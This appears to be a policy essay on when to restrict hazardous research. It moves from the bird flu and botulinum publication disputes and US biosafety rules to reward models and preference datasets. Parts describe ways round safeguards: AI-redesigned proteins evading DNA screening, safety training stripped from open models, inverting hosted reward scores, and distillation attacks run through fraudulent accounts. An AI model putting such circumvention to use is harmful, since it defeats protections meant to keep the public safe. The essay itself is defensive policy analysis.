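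NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk to public health, or the risk was so grave that no benefit could justify it. The majority concluded that neither exception applied. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and new evidence suggested that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Members also feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States seemed to be censoring research useful to public health.

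The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse almost immediately. To them, the altered virus seemed as dangerous as the natural one, and disease surveillance was too slow and patchy to make much use of the findings soon. The whole board had the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, so the disagreement was about how to interpret them. A criterion such as "directly misused" narrows the question, but experts can still disagree about whether a paper meets it.

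The reversal also had a practical reason. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that redaction was unworkable because there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted the job. The board's report described a "critical need" for such a system. Some members might have voted differently in March if one had existed, so the vote is weak evidence that they considered open publication the best option in principle.

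The health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, as NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's later. The Dutch government had instead tried export control, which countries normally use for goods such as weapons. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted at the time that such laws might affect publication whatever the American board advised.

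The redaction was never carried out, so the case can't show whether it would have prevented harm. It would also have come late, because Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public fight over whether to publish something can be hazardous, because people with bad intentions can learn from it which methods experts fear most. They add that the controversy may also reward researchers who want attention or citations.

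In January 2012, the influenza researchers Fouchier and Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

### A toxin sequence kept secret

In the next well-known case, Stephen Arnon chose to withhold his own data. His team at the California Department of Public Health had found bacteria from a sick baby that produced what looked like the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. In October 2013, the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on the discovery but, contrary to its usual policy, did not require the toxin's genetic sequence. The editors planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

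In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a senior official at the US health department wrote that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or block them, and had not recommended withholding the toxin's genetic sequence. This contradicted an editorial in the journal, quoted by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP in *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, which said the researchers had received approval to publish without the sequence after consulting several government agencies. The California department admitted that its own account had been wrong.

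NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reported that publishing without the sequence had been Arnon's idea. Federal officials had wanted a sample of the bacteria from him so that they could test existing treatments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for one in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. In September 2012, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to engage with him and might have to "declare defeat".

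Other scientists also had trouble getting the sequence. When Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for it, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to explain why he feared a weapon. Rummel doubted that anyone could make a weapon from the sequence alone, and he told NPR that even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years in Wisconsin, said that nobody could check whether this toxin was new without the bacteria or the sequence.

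The botulinum toxin turned out to be much less of a threat than the papers had suggested. Scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that the standard antitoxin, which the government already stockpiled, blocked it in mice and cell cultures. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC work, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin that may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. By December 2014, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the early CDC results, had published the toxin's sequence. NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported the test results that month.

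As Arnon and the editors wanted, the sequence stayed out of the public record until officials had good reason to think that a treatment worked, about 14 months after the papers appeared. But the CDC needed less than a year with the bacteria to learn this. If it had received them when it first asked, it would probably have known before the papers came out, and the reason for withholding the sequence would have disappeared.

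Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, drew a similar distinction in a commentary that CIDRAP summarised. He approved of a journal warning readers about a danger while leaving out the information an attacker would want, and of the controlled way in which vetted laboratories received the bacteria. But he thought the laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, and that Arnon's team could have shared the sequence under confidential agreements. Other scientists had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date on which it must become public, so that scientists could not use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

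A reviewer for the journal had instead proposed, before publication, waiting a year or two until treatments were ready and then publishing the papers with the sequence. Fouchier made the same point to the journalist Helen Branswell, asking why the researchers were in a hurry. David Hooper, one of the editors, answered that they thought other scientists needed to know promptly. Waiting would have avoided publishing a paper that nobody could check, but it would have left doctors without a warning about a toxin that seemed untreatable.

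Keeping the sequence secret also took work. Arnon told the editors that anyone could request it under California's public records law, and he asked them to write an editorial supporting the decision in case of a legal dispute. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives to guard against hackers.

### US policy since 2012

Since the bird flu dispute, US policy has focused on what the government funds. Epstein traces the rules up to 2024, and the table adds later ones.

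| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Funding agencies review work on 15 pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven dangerous effects |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | A higher level of review for work that could make the virus spread between mammals |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and other recipients of federal money oversee such research themselves |
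| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for work expected to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous in mammals |
| December 2017 | Health department framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Department-level review replaces the pause |
| May 2024 | Single policy combining the earlier ones | Due to take effect in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspends funding for dangerous work and orders a new policy |
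| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bans federal funding for the most dangerous work |

Under the 2013 framework, the department would fund an experiment only if it expected researchers to share the results broadly, so that the public would benefit. If officials could foresee that the results would be too dangerous to share, they were supposed to refuse funding at the start. This avoids the position the board had been in, when it had to decide after an experiment was finished whether to publish results that were both useful and dangerous.

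Epstein thinks the framework's most important condition was that the altered virus could plausibly have evolved in nature. Without this condition, a laboratory might create a threat that would never otherwise have existed and then justify the work as preparation for that threat. He criticises the 2024 policy for leaving the condition out. He also points out that the policy, like its predecessors, applied only to government-funded research, and that covering private work would need new regulations or a new law.

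People disagree about how restrictive these rules were. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported critics' complaint that the health department's review panel examined only a handful of experiments after 2017 and let almost all of them proceed. A high approval rate could mean that reviewers were lenient or that scientists stopped proposing work they expected the panel to reject. The small number of reviews is stronger evidence that the rules restricted little if, as the critics argue, some experiments that should have gone to the panel never reached it.

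The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed the executive order the day before. NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy two days after the order, in its *Implementation Update*. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared the necessary plans and procedures. The replacement did not appear until July 2026.

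That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is in force as of December 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Work that might meet the definition can be funded only after an independent panel finds that it does not. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

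Unlike the 2012 policy, the new one has no fixed list of pathogens and toxins. This addresses Lewis and colleagues' worry that hazardous work could fall outside such a list, but it also makes it harder for scientists to tell which research is covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund. Other experts say in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

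Much of the new system was still unfinished in the autumn. The policy gave agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to set up the independent panel and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described those requirements as pending. The executive order's suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued the guidance and set up the panel.

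The government has left decisions about publication largely to journals. Editors "could consider" a stricter review of papers that describe potentially dangerous work, and researchers must explain their precautions if a journal asks. Before the work starts, a funded team may have to agree to conditions on how it will share information. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. An editor who received papers like Fouchier's today would have more official advice than in 2011, but would still have to decide whether to publish them.

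Purely computational research is also largely exempt. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent without breaching the policy, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House has said it will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. For now, the policy would probably not prohibit the MegaSyn experiment, in which a drug company reversed a toxicity score on a computer.

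A separate policy covers the step from a computer design to a physical sample. NIH guidance of 13 November 2026 requires NIH-funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, starting no later than 13 July 2027. Suppliers have to recognise dangerous orders, and AI can make that harder.

### Releasing a study in tiers

The Paraphrase Project tested whether suppliers' screening programs would still recognise orders for harmful proteins that had been redesigned on a computer with freely available AI software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing programs could not do so reliably. Working with four companies, the researchers improved the programs so that they detected far more of the redesigned proteins, particularly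 those most likely to work like the originals.

Events happened in a different order here than in the bird flu and botulinum cases. Two of the researchers had described the problem in a technical report in October 2023, and the team developed and deployed the improvements before Science published the paper in October 2025. Computer security researchers often handle software flaws in the same way. This approach works when a few organisations can fix the problem, as the makers of screening programs could, but nobody could have sent a similar fix to everyone a new strain of flu might infect.

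Even after the improvements, some of the project's data and code could help someone find designs that still escaped detection. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that the team therefore arranged tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Anyone can read about the weakness and the evidence for it in *Science*, but access to the more sensitive material depends on who requests it.

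This arrangement fills the gap that Berns described in 2012. A willing organisation holds the details, so the journal does not have to choose between printing everything and losing part of the scientific record. The arrangement also resembles Keim's proposal for a third party without a stake in the research. Its value to science will depend on how quickly qualified people can get the material, since a slow or arbitrary reviewer could recreate the problems of the botulinum case.

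### Managed access to biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. They propose similar arrangements for AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. They argue that most of these tools add little to the risk of an attack and should have few or no restrictions. But a tool that predicts how easily a new virus will spread could help a vaccine developer or someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

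The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk and considers the kind of access users get. Only tools at the lowest level should be available for anyone to download in full. At higher levels, developers should check that users are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rises. The checks can be lighter if users only send requests to a tool on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still monitor how it is used.

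Carter and Butchello also distinguish between the parts of a tool that a developer might release. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. With both the code and the training data, a skilled person with enough computing power can build an equivalent tool. Withholding the finished model therefore helps only if training is too expensive for most people. The same reasoning applies to withholding a reward model whose preference dataset is public.

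Some companies work this way, though often partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, through the company's service, but only people at universities or other noncommercial organizations can download the model. EvolutionaryScale offers its largest protein model, ESM3, as a service and has released a smaller version for academic research. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

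Checking email addresses is easy but excludes some legitimate scientists, such as those who work independently. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two main principles and want platforms to publish their criteria and apply them consistently. They also ask funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly. Otherwise, a university laboratory could find it easier to put a model online for everyone than to host and monitor it for years.

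The framework is voluntary and rests on expert judgement. The NTI team interviewed six developers and funders about their experience of managing access, interviewed 15 people about the proposal, and held a workshop. These are reasonable ways to design a procedure, but they do not test whether it would stop a determined attacker, who might steal an account or work with a legitimate user. Carter and Butchello expect the details to change as people learn more about the risks.

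### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controlling the tools is harder if anyone can train a new one on public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) therefore proposes limits on the data. The proposal also appeared in *Science* in February 2026. More than 100 researchers had already called for data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

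The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Reviewers would assign each dataset to a level based on what an AI model could learn to do from it and how much that ability could contribute to a pandemic.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
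| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains |

Data at level 0 would have no restrictions, and controls would become stricter with each level above that. The controls would apply only to newly created data.

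A virus's genetic sequence by itself would usually belong to a lower level than the same sequence with laboratory measurements of what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and bodies are so complicated that a model can't easily work out a virus's effects from its genes alone. The measurements show those effects, and they are slow and expensive to produce, so an attacker would have more trouble replacing them.

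The evidence that withholding data weakens models comes from two large biological models whose developers left out data on viruses. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when it was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but not those of viruses that infect complex organisms, and it was poor at predicting how genetic changes would affect the fitness of human viruses.

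Some of Bloomfield's colleagues then restored part of the missing data by training Evo 2 further on the genomes of viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting sequences from other such viruses that it had not seen, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that could escape immunity. This makes it more likely that the missing data, rather than some other weakness of the model, had caused the poor results.

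The experiment also shows a weakness in leaving data out of a single model. Anyone with the model and the missing data can restore much of what the developer tried to keep out. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that society should control the most dangerous data at their source. If that worked, developers could release more models openly, because attackers would lack the data to retrain them.

These results support the general idea more than the exact levels. They concern sequences, most of which would fall into level 1 and many of which are already public. The case for the strictest controls, which would apply to laboratory measurements, relies mainly on the argument about biological complexity. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models learn to do this well, restricting measurements would achieve less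 and the levels would need revision. The researchers call for experiments that add or remove particular kinds of data and measure what changes.

The amount of data removed may also matter. When Campbell and colleagues removed only the most extreme molecules from chemical datasets, their models extrapolated from the rest. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed whole categories of viruses, which left the models with much less to extrapolate from. A narrow restriction hinders researchers less, but the gap it leaves may be easier for a model to fill.

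For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, secure computer systems in which approved scientists can analyse data without taking copies away. The scientists run their programs inside the system, and the operator checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to analyse medical records. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so the operator would also have to stop scientists from exporting models trained on the most hazardous material. Existing systems were not built for large AI training runs and might need special computing clusters.

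Other measures would help detect misuse after a scientist has received a copy. A provider could log every access, look for unusual downloads, or plant false records that no legitimate project would need. Hidden marks in the data could help trace a leak, but currently they may not survive editing or laboratory work.

### Outbreaks

Data controls could slow the response to an epidemic, when scientists in many countries need new measurements within days. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this objection and propose that governments lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because rapid sharing then brings large benefits to public health.

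The exemption would take effect only after someone had recognised an outbreak and judged it significant. Some of the most useful work happens earlier, when a few patients have unexplained symptoms and a laboratory wants to compare its findings with data from related viruses. Vaccine developers also need to build and test their methods before an emergency, and if restrictions were lifted only during an epidemic, they would have to do that work for years without the data.

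An exemption would also release data that could stay dangerous after the epidemic ended, since copies would still circulate. For a virus already infecting millions of people, the benefit would usually be worth that risk. The decision would be harder for a small outbreak of something very lethal, which is roughly how Arnon saw the botulinum case in 2013.

In that case the CDC, which had a legitimate reason to study the toxin, waited more than two years for a sample from another government laboratory. A formal system could do better by approving public health laboratories in advance and setting deadlines for answering their requests. But the hospital that sees the first patients with a new disease may not have been approved.

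## Which releases would justify restriction

The botulinum and bird flu disputes concerned findings that few people could have produced themselves. Most preference data are easy to replace, so developers can borrow only some of the life sciences' methods. Those methods fit best when a release contains dangerous information that is hard to discover.

### What carries over from biology

The argument for controlling biological data rests partly on two models that did poorly on virus tasks after their developers left out viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues, who proposed the Biosecurity Data Levels, assume that data give a model abilities closely related to the information they contain. Most preference data record which answer somebody liked, so on this assumption they should change how a model answers more than what it can do. Experiments on safety training mostly found this. Specialists' labels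 could have a different effect, but its size will be unknown until someone trains the same model with and without them.

The two fields also differ in how easily an attacker can replace what a developer withholds. Measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory and often months of work, while a judge model can cheaply replace general preference labels. Specialists' judgements and measured changes of opinion fall in between, since collecting them requires willing participants but no laboratory.

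The US government can enforce its rules on dangerous biology because it pays for much of the research. AI companies pay for their own preference data and can publish it without approval from a funder or a journal. Even if a conference rejected the accompanying paper, the data would still be online.

Websites and cloud companies are a more promising place to enforce a rule. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban on dangerous models could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud providers, which people use to obtain and run them. This is plausible for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but less so for a preference dataset that fits on a memory stick or a small reward model that runs on a home computer.

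Nobody can reliably undo a release in either field. Carter and Butchello expect that once every part of a biological AI tool is public, some version of it will probably always be available. But biology has later checks, because someone who has read a dangerous paper still has to obtain materials, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can refuse the order. A propagandist with a trained model faces fewer such checks. After a reward model is released, there are therefore more chances to stop an attack if the model could contribute to a physical weapon than if it helps with purely digital harm.

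In the botulinum case, secrecy hampered laboratories that needed to diagnose patients. Withholding preference data harms universities and small companies more than the largest AI companies, which can afford to collect their own. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a similar argument about open-weight models, which most governments, universities and startups need because they will never be able to build leading models from scratch. However, a few weeks' delay can lead to deaths in an epidemic, while a delayed audit of a reward model usually just leaves a fault in place for longer. Short restrictions are therefore easier to justify for preference data than for data about an outbreak.

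The most useful lesson from biology may be to decide early, as the 2013 bird flu framework asked funders to do. A developer who plans to pay specialists for labels can decide before work starts who may see them.

### A four-part test

Four questions cover most of what a developer needs to know before publishing a reward model or preference dataset.

1. What information does it contain that a freely available judge model lacks?
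2. How severe is the harm that this information could help someone cause?
3. What could an attacker use instead, and at what cost?
4. What would researchers and defenders lose if the developer withheld it?

The answer to question 1 can be enough to decide against restriction. If a judge model predicts held-out labels as well as a reward model trained on the remaining labels, publication gives an attacker little that is new, even if the subject is frightening. The judge should be an open-weight model, because a company can cut off an attacker's access to a hosted one.

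The result of this check can change as models improve. Judge models may have information in a year that they lack today, and the same specialist labels could do more damage when used to choose among the better plans that newer language models write. A decision to withhold should therefore have a review date, which wouldn't be useful for a decision to publish because a release can't be undone.

If the judge does worse, the developer has to weigh the remaining answers together. Let p be the amount by which publication raises the chance of some harm, H the cost of that harm, e the share of the added risk that a restriction would remove, and L the cost of the lost research. The restriction is worthwhile if

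p × e × H > L.

Suppose withholding a dataset would cost researchers $1 million and remove half the risk that publication adds. If the risk is an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, withholding the dataset is worthwhile when publication would raise the chance of the attack by more than 0.02 percentage points. If the risk is a $5 million fraud, the increase would have to be more than 40 percentage points.

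Nobody can estimate p to within 1 in 5,000, so developers can't use the formula to decide close cases. It does show why the same doubt could justify restricting information about pandemics but not about fraud. The formula is also easy to abuse, because anyone can multiply an invented probability by an enormous harm and call for secrecy. Asking question 1 first provides some protection, since the developer has to identify the specific information that would make an attack more likely.

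### Five hypothetical releases

| Release | Information a judge model lacks | Harm it could contribute to | Substitutes | What defenders would lose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness reward model | Very little | Bad advice, or fewer refusals | Judge models and other reward models | Audits of faults that chatbots may inherit | Full release |
| Crowdworkers' harmlessness comparisons | Very little | Fewer refusals | Free altered models | Material for filters and defences | Full release after a check of the worst answers |
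| Specialists' comparisons of answers about dangerous laboratory work | Possibly a great deal | A pandemic | Few | Better filters and safety tests | Managed access in a secure system |
| Reward model for persuasion | Measured changes of opinion | Large-scale propaganda | Partial | Research on manipulation | Hosted scoring, unless a judge model does as well |
| Toxicity predictor | Depends on its training data | Poisoning, if someone can make the compound | Public toxicity data | Safer medicines and chemicals | Full release if the training data are public, otherwise hosted scoring |

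The helpfulness reward model is the easiest case. Withholding it would prevent very little harm, because a judge model can also reward thorough answers to criminal questions, and it would make the reward model's faults harder to find. A very large reward model that writes out its reasoning is also a capable language model, so the developer should judge its release by what the model could do after someone retrained it.

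Most of the hazard in the crowdworkers' comparisons is in the answers. Untrained workers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which of two answers was more harmful, so their labels are unlikely to add much to what a judge model could provide. But if a recent model wrote the answers, a few might contain accurate instructions for something very dangerous. A specialist could read the answers graded as most severe and replace any such instructions with a neutral description, while keeping the labels. If the data also show how to trick a chatbot that is still in use, the developer should delay publication until the chatbot's owner has fixed the weakness. The Paraphrase Project likewise improved DNA screening before publishing.

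The specialists' comparisons are the best candidate for restriction, since an attacker would struggle to hire the specialists and a judge model may lack their knowledge. A reward model trained on the comparisons could be about as dangerous, so the developer should publish neither. Vetted biosecurity researchers could use the data inside a trusted research environment. This judgment depends on a prediction about what the comparisons would add. But publishing them by mistake could be disastrous, and restricting them unnecessarily would do little harm because few researchers need them.

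The developer could also make this dataset less hazardous by having specialists label each answer as safe or unsafe to show the public, instead of ranking which of two dangerous procedures would work better. The labels would identify which answers a filter should block. They would probably still reveal some information about what works, since a specialist is more likely to label an accurate answer unsafe, but much less than a ranking would.

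Whether to restrict the persuasion reward model is less certain. Its labels record how much people's opinions changed, which a judge model can only predict. But telling a model to focus on facts increased its persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. If a judge model predicts opinion changes as well as the reward model does, the developer should publish the reward model.

A hosted service suits a reward model that could be used for propaganda, because a propaganda campaign needs many more scores than a study does. Suppose each conversation has six turns and the user has the model score 12 possible replies at each turn, for a total of 72 scores. A campaign to talk to 100,000 voters would need 7.2 million scores, while a study with 1,000 participants would need 72,000. A limit on the number of scores per user could permit the study and stop the campaign.

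The toxicity predictor has the largest legitimate use of the five, since chemists rely on such tools to avoid harmful medicines. If its developer trained it on public measurements with published methods, a competent attacker could build an equivalent, and withholding it would mainly inconvenience drug researchers. A predictor trained on unpublished measurements of extremely toxic compounds would deserve more caution.

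A hosted version could hide the top of the scale. For a compound with predicted toxicity s, the service would return

min(s, T),

where T is a level at which no drug company would continue. Every compound above T would receive the same score. A chemist would still learn to abandon it, but someone searching for the most toxic compound would have no score to guide them beyond that point. The service would still show roughly where the dangerous compounds begin, so it would make misuse harder without preventing it.

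### How each option fails

Full release fails if the developer misjudges the hazard, because nobody can recall the copies.

Removing harmful answers but keeping their labels gives weak protection if the questions remain, since an attacker can have an altered model answer them again. It can also hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders can't train a filter to recognise harmful answers from labels alone. For this reason, only a few answers should be removed from the crowdworkers' data.

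Managed access fails when an approved user shares a copy or an attacker poses as a researcher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the company's arrangements for education, security research and startups, the same groups that managed access is meant to help. Bloomfield and colleagues note that providers lack good records of normal behaviour, so trying to spot unusual downloads leads to false alarms. Stricter checks would also delay honest applicants.

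Hosted scoring doesn't prevent reversal, because a user can multiply each score by minus one. But the provider can see what the user sends. Anthropic found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to produce rewards for reinforcement learning by grading answers against set criteria. Anthropic noticed accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says it traced them to particular DeepSeek researchers.

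Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such use, but its account suggests that monitoring can detect a fairly small operation. It counted just over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek's accounts, and only some of those exchanges involved grading. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls that use quite small.

Detection did not always stop prohibited use. Anthropic describes resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the prohibited requests with ordinary customers' traffic. A user can also stay within the limits and train a copy of the reward model on the scores it returns. The persuasion reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, so the 72,000 scores allowed for a modest study might be enough for a usable copy.

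A hosted service is also easier for a government to shut down. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Researchers who depended on a hosted reward model could lose access just as suddenly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user.

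Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence and the developer sets an end date so that the delay doesn't become permanent. Attackers may also find the same information in the meantime.

If everything is kept private, outsiders can't check the material, and an employee or a thief could still leak it. A published language model can help reveal the reward that trained it, so someone who wanted to keep the specialists' comparisons secret would have to withhold both the reward model and any language model trained on those comparisons.

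### Rules that cover this material

A European rule names this kind of data, but it requires disclosure and does not limit release. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies that the summary must cover data used for alignment and fine-tuning, and mentions feedback from AI systems, data that a company paid people to label, and human data from reinforcement learning. Open-source models are not exempt. Enforcement was due to start in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

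The summary needn't contain much detail. A company can describe the preference data it commissioned in a few sentences. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type the company used. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens, while BeaverTails contains about 10 million. The rule also applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so a university that published only a preference dataset wouldn't have to write a summary.

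The EU also has a voluntary code of practice with a chapter on safety and security, but the European Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Both this chapter and the risk framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI are about models. They could cover a reward model that is itself a very capable language model, but they are poorly suited to a file of preference comparisons.

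The US government has a voluntary review for new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that it exempts open-weight models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish its text. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the review mentions reward models. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill for federal guidance on distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes the bill as aimed at foreign campaigns against US companies. Such guidance might help someone who runs a hosted reward model, but it would not restrict what developers publish. Chinese law, US state laws and other companies' policies may contain more specific rules.

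US export controls might cover some specialist comparisons, although nobody wrote them with preference data in mind. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the controls apply to unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. Sharing it with a foreign colleague counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. The answers in a dataset on dangerous laboratory work could contain such information. It is less clear whether a label that only marks one answer as better would count.

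Licences can take a month or more, and the three lawyers warn that this delay discourages companies from letting foreign experts test their models. They also explain that the controls exempt certain information that is already public. The controls are therefore a poor substitute for a rule about publication, since they can burden a company that shares hazardous data only with a few vetted scientists.

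### The dispute over open releases

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument about openness. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions, had more than 270 signatories by early August. It argues that open models increase competition and let many people find and fix weaknesses, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also asks policymakers to invest in shared training materials, including datasets. The letter accepts that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Anthropic did not sign. Google and OpenAI did, even though they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

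Anthropic answered that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In its biology example, an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years.

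MacCarthy also opposes a general ban, but he would prohibit individual models that fail a safety review. Critics say such a review would be pointless because people can remove an open model's safety training within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes get around closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to omit them. That is a sound argument for keeping safeguards, but a review of an open-weight model would have to test it with its safety training removed, since attackers would use it that way. He accepts that a US ban would not reach companies abroad, and he wants the United States to cooperate with China on the most serious risks.

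The evidence on reward models partly supports both camps. Outsiders have found serious faults in published reward models, as we would expect if the letter is right. Anthropic's concern about biology applies strongly to the specialists' comparisons, but hardly at all to a helpfulness reward model or crowdworkers' votes.

The mandatory tests that Anthropic and MacCarthy favour would need a different method for preference data. A tester can question a language model directly, but to test a dataset they would have to train one model with it and another without it, then ask specialists to compare what the two can do. For most preference datasets, the test would cost more than the harm it could prevent. But a company that had already paid specialists to compare answers about dangerous laboratory work could reasonably pay for the test too before letting outsiders use the data.
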